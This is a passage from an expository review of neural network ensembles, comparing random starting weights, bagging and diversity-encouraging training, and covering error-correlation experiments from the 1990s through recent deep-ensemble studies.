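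Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on the intermediate outputs of a trained ResNet, using only an eighth of the channels (the separate feature maps that a layer produces). In one case, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but an ensemble's fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They regard this as strong evidence that many channels carry sufficient features. One would also expect this result from the ambiguity decomposition if the smaller inputs made the members less accurate mainly by making them more variable.

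If distilled networks have already learned most of the ensemble's features, averaging several of them should add little. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, averaging ten distilled networks raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for ten ordinary networks. The smaller gain fits the theory, though the distilled networks evidently still differed in useful ways.

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that ensembles of deep networks do not work by reducing variance. In an article for Microsoft Research, they point out that 100 networks are typically no better than ten, but averaging theory predicts the same plateau. Their own mechanism is also seed variance as Neal and colleagues define it, since the seed determines which features a network learns and therefore what it outputs. The distinctive parts of their theory are the source of that variance and whether a wider network would still have it.

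### What each theory predicts for real networks

With fixed features, a wider model contains more of the features that an ensemble would collect, so widening removes the variance due to the seed. If real networks behave this way, an ensemble and a single network with the same number of parameters should be about equally accurate and make mostly the same mistakes. Ensemble members should also agree with each other more as they get wider. Dern and colleagues point out that their argument doesn't depend on the test data, so an ensemble should have no special advantage under distribution shift.

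A network that learns its features stops learning new ones once it fits most of its training data, even if it has capacity left. An ensemble should therefore beat a larger network on data where each class has several features that are each enough to identify it, and a network trained to imitate the ensemble should get much of the same gain. On data without that structure, the ensemble's advantage should disappear. Even in this theory, no ensemble can use a feature that no training run learns.

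Real networks probably lie between the two, since training changes their features to varying degrees. Kim and colleagues' results with language models support the case for learned features. They trained on only 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) with carefully tuned weight decay. They estimated that a single model's log loss would level off at 3.43 as its size increased, while the loss of an ensemble of fixed-size models would fall to 3.34 as members were added. An ensemble of three was already below 3.43. They suggest that Allen-Zhu and Li's theory explains these results.

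*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites two studies with different results. Zhang and Bottou (2023) found that a large network performed about as well as an ensemble of narrower networks with the same total number of parameters when the test data resembled the training data. Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two at equal computation under distribution shift, and the large network did worse. Fixed features can explain the first result but not easily the second.

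## Experiments with small networks, 1990 to 2004

In the 1990s, a typical experiment used networks with one hidden layer and a few hundred training examples. These networks took little computation to train, so researchers could produce many of them and count how often two failed on the same input. Most of these experiments found that changing the starting weights did little to make the networks fail on different inputs, contrary to what Hansen and Salamon had expected in 1990.

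### Hansen and Salamon's seven networks

A network's training error has many local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve. Hansen and Salamon argued that networks with different starting weights would end in different minima, generalise differently from the same examples, and so make errors on different inputs.

They tested this on an artificial problem with ten classes. Each input was a list of 20 binary digits, or equivalently a corner of a 20-dimensional hypercube. They trained seven networks on 100 examples and tested them at noise levels from 0 to 20%.

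The ensemble made far more errors than the binomial formula predicts for independent members. Hansen and Salamon therefore adopted Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are harder than others. They estimated the distribution of the difficulty θ from the members' average error alone, using the principle of maximum entropy. The principle selects, from all distributions with the right average, the one that assumes the least beyond it. For a quantity between 0 and 1, this gives the density

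$$h(\theta) = \frac{\lambda e^{-\lambda\theta}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

where λ is set to match the average error. If that average is below 50%, λ is positive and easy inputs are more common than hard ones. The failure rate of a very large majority vote, which is the share of inputs with θ above 1/2, works out to

$$P(\theta > 1/2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\lambda/2}}$$

The table applies these formulas to a majority vote. With ten classes, a plurality vote would do somewhat better.

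| Average error of a member | Vote of 7, independent errors | Vote of 7, maximum-entropy difficulty | Limit for many networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 12.6% | 23.7% | 20.8% |

Hansen and Salamon predicted limits of 0, 0.4%, 3%, 9% and about 20%, from the lowest noise level to the highest. By the formula above, the average member error is about 9% when the limit is 0.4%, and about 29% when the limit is 20%. So a large ensemble would remove nearly all the errors when there is little noise, but only about a third when there is a lot.

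These limits are extrapolated from a single number per noise level, with the rest of the distribution assumed from the maximum-entropy principle. For members with low error rates, this assumption implies that two of them fail together about twice as often as independent members would, regardless of how they were trained. Measurements on other tasks gave much larger multiples.

Hansen and Salamon also compared an ensemble whose networks shared one training set with an ensemble whose networks each had an independent set. The second was clearly better. Each network learned from 100 examples in both cases, so the networks should have been about equally accurate individually, and the improvement must have come from errors that overlapped less. But the seven independent sets held 700 examples in total, compared with 100 in the shared set, so the result doesn't show that separate sets are better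 than training every network, or a single network, on all 700.

Brown and colleagues credit Hansen and Salamon with the often-repeated condition that a majority vote is more accurate than any of its members if and only if the members are accurate and diverse. "Accurate" means better than random guessing, and "diverse" means making different errors on new inputs. The condition holds when errors are independent but not in general, as the earlier example of three methods with different weaknesses showed.

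### Starting weights, training sets and sensors

The most detailed measurements of error overlap from this period come from networks trained to diagnose faults in a ship's diesel engine. Sharkey, Sharkey and Chandroth (1996), in *Diverse neural net solutions to a fault diagnosis problem*, trained networks to tell whether the engine was injecting fuel too early, too late or at the right time. The networks used simulated readings of the pressure and temperature inside a cylinder. Sharkey and Sharkey published the full tables of error correlations in 1997.

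The experiment used nine separate training sets of 150 examples, a test set of 314 and a second test set of 100. Training on each set from nine sets of starting weights produced 81 networks for each of three kinds of input (pressure, temperature, or both combined). The pressure networks classified an average of 98.33% of the first test set correctly, with a range from 96.8% to 99.4%. The temperature and combined networks did about equally well.

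| What differed between the networks | Range of error correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Training set, all pressure data | 0.17 to 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Kind of input | three quarters within 0.05 of zero, highest 0.77 | |

At an error rate of 1.67%, a correlation of 0.96 means that when one network is wrong on a case, another trained from different starting weights is also wrong about 96% of the time. For networks trained on separate training sets, the figure is about 55%. If the correlation were zero, it would be 1.67%, the second network's overall error rate. Combining networks that differed only in starting weights would therefore have hardly improved reliability for this engine.

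The theory of voting did not settle whether shared errors come mainly from the inputs or from the training set. If these correlations describe single pairs of networks, the inputs contribute more on this task. The errors of networks with separate training sets still have a correlation of 0.54, because some inputs are hard whatever the training set. Sharing a training set raises the correlation by 0.42, to 0.96, so new starting weights alone can remove only 0.04 from a perfect correlation of 1.

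The correlations probably don't describe single pairs of networks, though. No pressure network made more than about ten errors on the 314 cases, and two networks with so few errors can't have a correlation between 0.95 and 1. Most of the values for starting weights are in that range, so they must combine the results of several networks. For the comparisons between kinds of input, Sharkey and Sharkey state that each value compares two groups of nine networks. If they averaged each group's errors before correlating them, the positive values overstate the correlation between individual members. The order of the three rows is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

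The low correlations in the last row make sense because the networks had different evidence. A pressure reading close to the boundary between two diagnoses may come with a temperature reading that isn't. The highest correlation between a pressure network and a temperature network was 0.40. The higher values all involve networks that received both readings, and so shared some evidence with the networks they were compared to. Most of the pairs also had different training sets, so the fall from 0.54 to nearly zero is a better measure of what the second sensor added than the fall from 0.96.

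A study by Duin and Tax, cited by Brown and colleagues, supports this pattern. It found that training one type of classifier on different sets of measurements was far more effective than training different types on the same measurements. However, few tasks offer a choice of sensors, and the engine's two sensors existed only in a simulator. On a real ship, a fault that the simulator's designers left out could mislead both sets of networks.

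### Four levels of diversity

Sharkey and Sharkey also proposed a scale for describing how the errors of an ensemble overlap on a test set:

- At Level 1, no two members are ever wrong on the same input. A majority vote of three or more is then always right.
- At Level 2, some errors coincide, but the majority is right on every input. This takes at least five members, since two of them must be able to fail without losing the vote.
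- At Level 3, the majority is sometimes wrong, but at least one member is right on every input.
- At Level 4, every member is wrong on at least one input.

The level is a guide to how to combine the members. A simple vote is enough at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 at least one member is always right, so giving some members more weight might recover the right answer. At Level 4 no weighting of the members' choices can be right every time. Removing a member can sometimes move an ensemble to a better level, if that also eliminates the coincident errors.

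The scale classifies an ensemble by its worst input, which makes it a poor measure of reliability. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with two ensembles tested on 100 inputs each. In the first, the errors fit Level 1 on 20 inputs, Level 2 on 25, Level 3 on 40 and Level 4 on 15. In the second, the counts are 55, 25, 15 and 5. Both ensembles rank at Level 4, but a majority vote, which is right at Levels 1 and 2, would be right on 45 inputs in the first and 80 in the second. Brown and colleagues suggest reporting the counts instead of a single level.

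An ensemble's level also depends on the size of the test set, since testing on more inputs can worsen the level but never improve it. Adding networks can worsen it too. Three networks that never fail on the same input are at Level 1, but thirty networks of the same quality will almost certainly share some errors, although their vote may be more reliable.

### A perfect score on the diesel engine

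Sharkey and Sharkey used the correlations to pick three networks, trained on different kinds of input, that made no coincident errors on the first test set. The three networks' vote was right on all 314 cases in that set and all 100 cases in the second.

The first of these scores is not evidence of reliability, because Sharkey and Sharkey chose the ensemble's members using the same 314 cases they scored it on. With 81 networks for each kind of input, there were more than half a million possible trios. Finding a perfect one didn't require much searching. An average network made about five errors, and for three independent networks with five errors each, the chance that no two fail on the same case is 78% on a test set of this size.

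The second score comes from cases that played no part in the choice, but 100 cases are too few to show that the ensemble never fails. Even a system with an error rate of 3% would get them all right about one time in twenty. A single network with an error rate of 1.67% would do so about 19% of the time (0.9833¹⁰⁰), and three such networks with independent errors would do so about 92% of the time. The perfect score is therefore some evidence for the ensemble, favouring it over a single network by a factor of about five.

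In another experiment, Sharkey and Sharkey made three networks differ without using a second sensor. One network learned from the ordinary pressure readings. Another received the readings after they had passed through the first layer of a network trained to reproduce its input, and the third after they had passed through a network with random, untrained weights. The three networks were right on 99.3%, 98.1% and 95.7% of the first test set, and no two failed on the same case in either test set.

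This result has the same weakness, since Sharkey and Sharkey tried several transformations and kept two that gave no coincident errors on the first test set. Many of the others produced data that networks couldn't learn from, or errors that closely matched those of the original network. At these rates, the three networks would have made about seven errors in total on the second test set. If their errors had overlapped as much as those of networks with different starting weights, some coincident errors would probably have appeared. So the experiment suggests that distorting the inputs can reduce the overlap between networks' errors, at least when the transformations are selected for this, but one of the networks had several times the error rate of the original.

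### Partridge's ranking of the sources of difference

Derek Partridge, a computer scientist who also came to ensembles from software engineering, tried to rank the ways of making networks differ. In *Use of Methodological Diversity to Improve Neural-Network Generalization*, Yates and Partridge (1996) adapted Littlewood and Miller's model of programs written by different methods. They treated each way of producing networks as a method with its own population of networks, and compared methods by how useful their differences were to an ensemble.

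On synthetic data sets with more than 150,000 examples, Partridge found that changing the type of network had the largest effect, followed by changing the structure of the training set and then the number of hidden units. Changing the random starting weights had the smallest effect, according to the summary by Brown and colleagues.

Initial conditions ranked last, but they can still have an effect. *Network Generalization Differences Quantified* (Partridge, 1996) begins from the observation that small changes in them can produce networks that generalise very differently. That fits Hansen and Salamon's expectation better than it fits the engine experiment, where networks with different starting weights made nearly the same errors.

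In *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996), Partridge and Yates, like Sharkey and Sharkey, recommended training more networks than the system needs and then choosing the best combination. They compared three ways of choosing. Selection is sensible when networks take little compute to train, but the builder then needs fresh test data to measure the chosen ensemble's reliability.

### Bagging and cross-validation against random weights

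Sharkey and Sharkey had doubts about resampling because two samples of the same data can lead to the same errors, and because each network learns from fewer distinct examples and so makes more errors. *Improving Committee Diagnosis with Resampling Techniques*, by Parmanto, Munro and Doyle, compared resampled ensembles with ensembles whose networks differed only in their starting weights.

The experiments used three tasks with two classes each. In the artificial task, networks trained on 200 points and then had to decide whether a point lay above or below a noisy sine wave. The other two tasks used real medical data to classify breast cell samples as benign or malignant, and to detect liver cancer from blood measurements and other patient data. For the medical tasks, the networks trained on three quarters of the data and were tested on the rest, with the quarters rotated so that every case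 was tested once.

Their version of bagging used only the distinct examples in each bootstrap sample, which left the other examples available for deciding when to stop training. Their other method divided the data into parts and left out a different part for each member, as in cross-validation, a standard way of estimating a model's error.

| Task | Source of difference | Average member's error | Error correlation | Ensemble's error |
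|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | Starting weights | 13.3% | 0.87 | 11.8% |
| | Bagging | 12.9% | 0.57 | 8.4% |
| | Cross-validation | 15.7% | 0.33 | 9.8% |
| Breast cancer | Starting weights | 2.7% | 0.96 | 2.5% |
| | Bagging | 3.1% | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| | Cross-validation | 3.2% | 0.80 | 1.6% |
| Liver cancer | Starting weights | 26.0% | 0.89 | 23.3% |
| | Bagging | 26.0% | 0.70 | 19.7% |
| | Cross-validation | 26.9% | 0.55 | 19.1% |

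On all three tasks, both resampling methods produced more accurate ensembles than random starting weights alone, with bagging cutting the error by 15 to 29% and cross-validation by 17 to 35%. Resampling usually made the individual networks less accurate, as Sharkey and Sharkey said it could, but the lower correlation between their errors more than made up for this.

The sine wave results show that the lowest correlation doesn't always give the best ensemble. Cross-validation reduced the correlation to 0.33, compared with 0.57 for bagging, but its members made so many more errors that the ensemble performed worse than the bagged one. Parmanto and colleagues found that the correlation fell as the training sets overlapped less. Less overlap generally means leaving out more data, a trade-off that Sollich and Krogh worked out for linear models.

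The sizes of these gains are uncertain. On the breast cancer data, which cover 699 samples, the difference between 2.5% and 1.6% is about six samples. The published figures also use the best network size for each method, which may make all the methods look better than they are. On the liver cancer data, always answering "no cancer" would have been wrong for only 13% of patients, half the error rate of the average network. Parmanto and colleagues presumably gave extra weight to the few patients who had cancer, so these figures are not simple counts of mistakes. The methods ranked in the same order on three quite different tasks, which is more convincing than any one of the differences.

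### The 2004 verdict on starting weights

In their 2004 survey, Brown and colleagues wrote that researchers generally considered random starting weights the least effective way to achieve good diversity. By then, many authors used ensembles built this way only as a baseline for their own methods to beat. The survey supports this view with Partridge's ranking, the comparison by Parmanto and colleagues, and an earlier experiment by Noel Sharkey, John Neary and Amanda Sharkey.

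One experiment varied the starting weights systematically instead of at random. It placed the initial output weights at points throughout a circle of radius 10 and trained each network on a fuzzy version of exclusive-or, a logical problem whose answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. The starting point affected whether training succeeded and how long it took. But the networks that learned the training data made very similar errors on new data.

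Sharkey and Sharkey concluded that a set of training data usually leads to only one function, and that the starting weights affect only whether and how quickly a network learns it. If this is right, changing the data is the only way to change the errors of networks that have learned their training examples.

Hansen and Salamon's argument has a gap. Many local minima don't imply many different patterns of error, because different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the output. A network with ten hidden units in one layer therefore has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent arrangements of any one solution. Training runs could end in a different minimum every time and still produce networks that make the same errors.

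The evidence was still mixed in 2004. *Popular Ensemble Methods*, published by David Opitz and Richard Maclin in 1999, compared ensemble methods on 23 data sets, far more than Parmanto and colleagues had used. One baseline was an ensemble of networks trained on the full data set, differing only in their starting weights. Opitz and Maclin found it surprisingly effective, often about as accurate as bagging, but they still recommended bagging for both networks and decision trees.

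Opitz and Maclin's result doesn't directly contradict the survey's ranking, because they measured accuracy and the survey ranked methods by diversity. Members that train on all the data can be accurate enough to make up for errors that overlap more. Brown and colleagues themselves report that Ludmila Kuncheva tested many measures of diversity and found that none was strongly linked to the accuracy of a majority vote. A method that ranks last for diversity may therefore still produce good ensembles.

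This conclusion also applies only to the usual method of drawing small random starting weights, which starts all the networks fairly close together, near the point where every weight is zero. Brown and colleagues describe a method by Maclin and Shavlik that starts networks far from that point, so that training can reach more of the local minima. It gave significantly better results than standard starting weights on two real data sets. Brown and colleagues found very little other work of this kind.

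### Small data sets and few errors

Training data looked important in these experiments and starting weights unimportant, partly because the training sets were small. The engine networks learned from 150 examples and the sine-wave networks from 200. With so few examples, a different sample can easily move the boundary between two classes, so the variance due to the training data is large.

The seed variance was probably small because the sine-wave networks had only two inputs and between 4 and 16 hidden units, so there were few ways for them to fit 200 points. A network with millions of weights and images for inputs can fit its training data in many ways that differ on new images. Hansen and Salamon's argument depends on minima that compute different functions, and larger networks can have many more of these. In later experiments with deep networks, random starts beat bootstrap samples, reversing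 the earlier ranking.

Easy tasks also leave few errors to compare. If two engine networks each make five errors on 314 cases, a single shared error raises their correlation from about −0.02 to 0.19, so a few unusual test cases can decide whether the networks appear independent. Near-zero correlations are especially hard to interpret with so few errors, because two independent networks would share an error on only about one such test set in thirteen. It would take thousands of test cases to distinguish independent networks from networks that fail together five times as often as independence predicts, and none of the tests on real medical data had many more than a thousand.

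## Experiments with deep networks: random starts against resampled data

By the mid-2010s, image classifiers had many layers and millions of weights, and they trained on tens of thousands of photographs or more. Ensembles of these networks performed better when their members started from different random weights than when they trained on different bootstrap samples. Parmanto and colleagues had found the opposite in the 1990s. Researchers have since looked for the reason by comparing what networks from different seeds compute, and by varying the seed and the data separately.

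### Training every member on all the data

In 2015, Stefan Lee and colleagues compared random starts with bagging for deep image networks. Members trained on the whole data set from random starting weights made a more accurate ensemble than bagged members. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) independently came to the same conclusion in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wanted a network's stated probabilities to be trustworthy, and in particular less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Their deep ensemble had five members by default, and adding bagging made the results worse.

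Lakshminarayanan and colleagues explain that bagging suits methods that always reach the same solution from the same data, because resampling makes the members differ. A neural network has many local optima, and a new seed is enough to reach a different one. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples and may add little diversity. They therefore preferred to train each member on the full data set to reduce its bias, and to reduce the variance by averaging. Sollich and Krogh had reached the same conclusion from a linear model, for members whose training is noisy enough.

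These comparisons left open whether resampling produces useful differences between members, but not enough to make up for the lost data, or whether it adds hardly anything to the differences that the seeds already produce.

### Adjusting for distinct examples

Bagged members train on fewer distinct examples than members trained on the full dataset, which could hide any benefit from the differences that resampling creates between them. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* by adjusting for the number of distinct examples. Even after the adjustment, bootstrap ensembles gave no benefit over simpler baselines.

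Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, cite the same work for the claim that bagging does poorly because it loses distinct examples. The two readings are compatible, since the lost examples can explain why bagged ensembles do worse than ordinary ones, while the adjustment shows that restoring them doesn't make bagging better. Drawing larger samples wouldn't help much either. Including 95% of the examples takes about three times as many draws as there are examples, and by then the members' training sets are nearly the same.

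The result is limited to small ensembles and tasks with little label noise. With noisy labels, networks trained on different samples of the same data can give quite different answers, so resampling has more variance to reduce.

### Different starts lead to different functions

Random seeds can replace resampling only if networks trained from different seeds make different predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this with two measures. The first was the cosine similarity between two networks' weights, which is 1 if the weight vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The second was the share of test images on which the two networks choose different classes.

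Disagreement on test images is the more important measure, since networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

Copies of the network saved at different times in one training run soon had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks from separate runs were about equally accurate but disagreed on far more images, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles to each other. Fort and colleagues also drew a map that placed similar sets of predictions close together, and on it each run followed its own path and ended in its own region.

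They then tried to get the same variety from a single run. Starting from one trained network, they made new ones by moving its weights in random directions, by switching off random parts of it, or by drawing weights from a normal distribution fitted to weights from the run. These samples could have quite different weights and still make much the same predictions. Moving further from the original network produced more disagreement, but accuracy fell too quickly for the samples to match independent runs, which were both accurate and different from one another.

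The likely reason is that each training run settles early into a region of low error near its random starting point, and these starting points are far apart in a space with millions of dimensions. Later steps refine the solution within that region, and small random changes to the finished network also stay within it. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory offers one account of how the regions could differ, which is that networks in different regions have learned different features from among several that are each sufficient.

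Fort and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the data order separately, and the starting weights had the larger effect. But even networks from fully independent runs disagreed less than they would have if their predictions had been uncorrelated, so networks that learn different functions still share many of their errors. If two networks were each wrong on 10% of images and their errors were independent, they would disagree on at least 18% of images.

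In a larger study, *Agree to Disagree*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained 100 networks for each of ten designs on each of three image collections, 3,000 in all. They examined the probability each network gave to the correct class. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the distribution of these probabilities was almost the same for every network of a given design, but the probabilities for individual images varied widely from one network to the next.

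The theory of averaging guarantees only that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member under a convex loss. If all members have nearly the same overall loss, the average member is nearly as good as the best one, so an ensemble that beats the average member will normally beat the best one too. On any single image, some member gives the correct class at least as high a probability as the ensemble does, but the ensemble has a lower overall loss than any one member because that member changes from image to image.

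### Pushing members to disagree

Negative correlation learning was built on the idea that if some disagreement between members helps, more might help further. Many later methods add a reward for disagreement to the training objective. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four such rewards on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Most of the ensembles had four members, but those for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, had three.

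One of the rewards uses the gap between the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss as its measure of diversity. The training objective is

$$\text{loss of the ensemble} + (1 + \gamma) \times \big(\text{average loss of the members} - \text{loss of the ensemble}\big)$$

At γ = 0, the training loss is the members' average loss, so they train as in an ordinary deep ensemble. Negative values of γ encourage disagreement and positive values discourage it. At γ = −1, only the ensemble's loss counts, and the members train as parts of one large network.

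Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. For ensembles of 18-layer ResNets on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with ordinary training to 71.1% at γ = −0.5 and 70.2% at γ = −0.9. Discouraging disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ones did as well or better.

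Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to predictions that are already correct. Suppose four members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's log loss is 0.01, and the members can hardly disagree unless at least one becomes less accurate. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to 0.89 and the log loss rises to 0.11. Large classifiers are confident and correct on most inputs, so most of the disagreement that training adds raises the loss. Small networks make more predictions that are uncertain or wrong, and changing those may lower it.

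To work better, the reward for disagreement would have to affect only the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, and nothing in the training objective identifies those in advance. Abe and colleagues found that the reward mostly increased disagreement on test images that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. This was also true of small networks, but they made more errors that the extra disagreement could correct.

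Two further tests support the explanation. In regression, members can miss in opposite directions and still average to the right answer, and encouraging disagreement did help large regression networks. It also harmed classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions, less than it harmed ordinary classifiers.

Disagreement can also make an ensemble worse when it isn't deliberately encouraged. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from networks of many designs. Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those that mixed designs did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the most accurate networks, which disagreed little. A more accurate network is therefore usually a better choice than a more unusual one, at least if the aim is a low average loss. Networks that seldom disagree are less useful for detecting errors, though,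 because a comparator relies on differences between their outputs.

### How much variance comes from the seed

Training networks on every combination of several data sets and several seeds makes it possible to measure how much of the variation between networks comes from the data and how much from the seeds. This can show why bagged ensembles are more or less accurate than ordinary ones, while comparing their accuracy shows only which method is better.

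Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested both random starts and resampled data on four classification tasks. For most tasks they made 25 resampled versions of the training data and trained 25 networks with different random seeds on each, plus 25 on the original data. ImageNet required too much computation for that, so they used ten of each. Their measure of disagreement uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the first class a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.1. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, their average has an entropy of 0.693, and the disagreement is 0.368. If the networks give identical probabilities, the disagreement is zero.

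This quantity splits exactly into two parts. The seed part is the disagreement among networks that share a training set, averaged over the training sets. The data part is the disagreement that remains between training sets after averaging over seeds. The table gives the ratio of the data part to the seed part, estimated from a line fitted through the test inputs.

| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part, reweighted data | Data part ÷ seed part, bootstrap samples |
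|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | not tested |
| News articles by topic | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The seed part was larger in every case. If the entropies are treated as variances, an unlimited number of seeds would remove about 81% of the variation between networks on CIFAR-10, where the ratio is 0.24, and about 62% on the skin lesions, where it is 0.61.

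The third column probably understates the effect of the data, because it comes from a milder kind of resampling that keeps every example and gives each a random weight. A network large enough to fit every label will fit an example whether its weight is high or low, so changing the weights may hardly change the result. With ordinary bootstrap samples, which leave some examples out, the ratio for CIFAR-10 more than doubles. Fresh data could have an even larger effect, as the nearest-neighbour example showed. However, the ratios are slightly inflated, because averages over a limited number of seeds still contain some seed variation. This would account for about 0.04 of most ratios and about 0.1 of the ImageNet one.

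Jain and Bates present these results as a frequentist justification of deep ensembles, meaning one based on how results would vary if the data were drawn again. They prove that, as the data set grows, disagreement over resampled data converges to a standard Bayesian measure of what the model has yet to learn from data. They argue that deep ensembles approximate this measure because the ensembles capture most of that disagreement. One step in the argument is weak, because the theorem assumes that each resampled data set determines the fitted model, in which case changing the random seed would produce no disagreement. Jain and Bates concede that some of the assumptions are tenuous for deep networks. Their measurements don't depend on the theorem and are the more useful contribution.

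The ratios don't imply their further suggestion, that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would. More data can also reduce the seed part, by leaving fewer ways to fit all the examples, and it can reduce bias, which a bigger ensemble of the same networks can't.

### Regression on smaller data sets

In regression the training data matter more. Sluijterman and colleagues tested networks with three small hidden layers on standard regression data sets. They fitted a model to each real data set, treated it as the truth, and generated new target values from it with realistic noise. They then trained 50 networks on the same set of targets and 50 more on a different set each. The extra variance in the second group is due to the targets. The table shows the share of variance due to the targets, and the variance that would remain after averaging five seeds,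 according to the formula for deep ensembles.

| Simulated task | Share of variance due to the targets | Left after averaging 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 38% | 50% |
| Strength of concrete | 50% | 60% |
| Energy use of buildings | 46% | 57% |
| Movement of a robot arm | 37% | 50% |

Five networks with independent targets would leave only 20%. The true gap is probably wider, because the inputs stayed the same throughout and an entirely new data set would change those too.

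On a large set of protein measurements, the targets caused most of the variance when there were fewer than 5,000 examples. With more examples, their share fell but remained significant. In classical statistics, this variance should be inversely proportional to the number of examples, but Sluijterman and colleagues saw a slower decline, closer to one over the square root of that number.

Even here, the bagged ensembles' root mean squared error was often around 20% higher than the deep ensembles'. Resampling therefore added more error by making each member less accurate than it removed by reducing data variance.

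Sluijterman and colleagues therefore used resampling only to measure how much predictions vary with the training data. Their method, bootstrapped deep ensembles, first trains an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members still produce the forecast. It then repeats the last 30% of each member's training with new targets, simulated from that member's predictions and noise estimate. Because the retraining starts late, the member tends to stay near the same solution, so the change in its output mostly reflects the new targets. The retraining adds 30% to the training computation.

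They judged the method by its confidence intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. On the simulated concrete data, the intervals' coverage was typically off by about 16 percentage points with this method, 29 with an ordinary deep ensemble and 57 with bagging. The ordinary ensemble's intervals tended to be too narrow because they left out the data variance. Intervals that are too narrow undermine a claim of reliability more dangerously than ones that are too wide, because the members' agreement makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

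Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, confirmed the omission with a crossed design, training ten networks on each of 20 data sets drawn from an artificial source. A deep ensemble of ten matched the variance due to random seeds but missed the variance due to the data. Bootstrap ensembles should in principle include both, but they fell short of the total. On a large set of real taxi journeys, however, the data variance was smaller than the seed variance, in line with the shift Sluijterman and colleagues saw as data sets grew.

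The networks also failed on the artificial task in a way that neither changing the random seed nor training on new data would have exposed. In one region the true function oscillated rapidly, but regularisation kept the networks smooth, so they all missed the oscillations in much the same way. The ensemble's members agreed closely there and modelled the error as noise, although the data contained almost none. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove, and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

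### Why the small networks of the 1990s were different

The networks that diagnosed engine faults made nearly identical errors when trained from different starting weights, with a correlation of 0.96. Later experiments with deep networks produced a different result, but they differed from the engine-fault experiment in several ways, and no experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

The loss of distinct examples is the weakest explanation. The loss was just as large in the 1990s, when Parmanto and colleagues' bagged networks were about as accurate individually as the others on two of three tasks. It may harm deep networks more, but it can't explain why the benefit of resampling has also disappeared, as Nixon and colleagues' adjustment suggests.

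Networks trained from different starting weights can make highly correlated errors even on a hard task. The engine networks made so few errors that they had little room to differ, but in the liver cancer task the average network was wrong on 26% of cases, and the error correlation was still 0.89.

The regression results support the idea that the data matter more when the data set is small, but a small data set is not enough by itself to make the data part larger than the seed part. When Jain and Bates repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with only 5% of the images, or 2,500, the data part was still only 0.21 times the seed part. The data dominated at that size in the protein experiment, where the networks were much smaller and the targets were noisy. This suggests that the number of examples matters mainly in relation to the size of the network and the noise in the labels.

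Network size is the best-supported explanation. Abe and colleagues found opposite effects in small and large networks trained on the same images, though they varied the training objective, not the data. In Jain and Bates' experiments, the data mattered most for the skin-lesion task, where a large network trained on other photographs supplied fixed features and only a small two-layer network on top was trained from scratch. That task is the most similar to the experiments of the 1990s, but it also had the fewest examples, so its results can't separate the effect of network size from that of the number of examples.

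Sources of randomness other than starting weights, such as data order and dropout, probably contribute to the reversal, but they can hardly be the main reason for it. Starting weights had a larger effect than data order in Fort and colleagues' experiments, and varying only the starting weights gave most of the benefit in Kim and colleagues' language models.

There is little reason to resample when training a large network on a large data set with clean labels. Someone fitting a small network to a few hundred noisy medical records is working in conditions closer to those of the 1990s, and has good reason to compare bagging with random starts on held-out cases before choosing.

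## Experiments on the size of the gain: equal cost, new conditions and applied tasks

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one of them. Many experiments compare the ensemble with its average member, but on log loss or squared error the ensemble always does at least as well, however similar its members are. To decide whether the extra computation is worthwhile, a builder needs a stricter baseline, such as the best member or a single larger network, and needs to know whether the gain holds on inputs unlike the training data.

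### Four small networks against one wide network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether a deep ensemble does anything that an equally accurate single network can't. They gathered 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies. To these they added five networks of each of ten designs for CIFAR-10 and five of each of three designs for ImageNet. Most of their ensembles averaged the probabilities of four networks.

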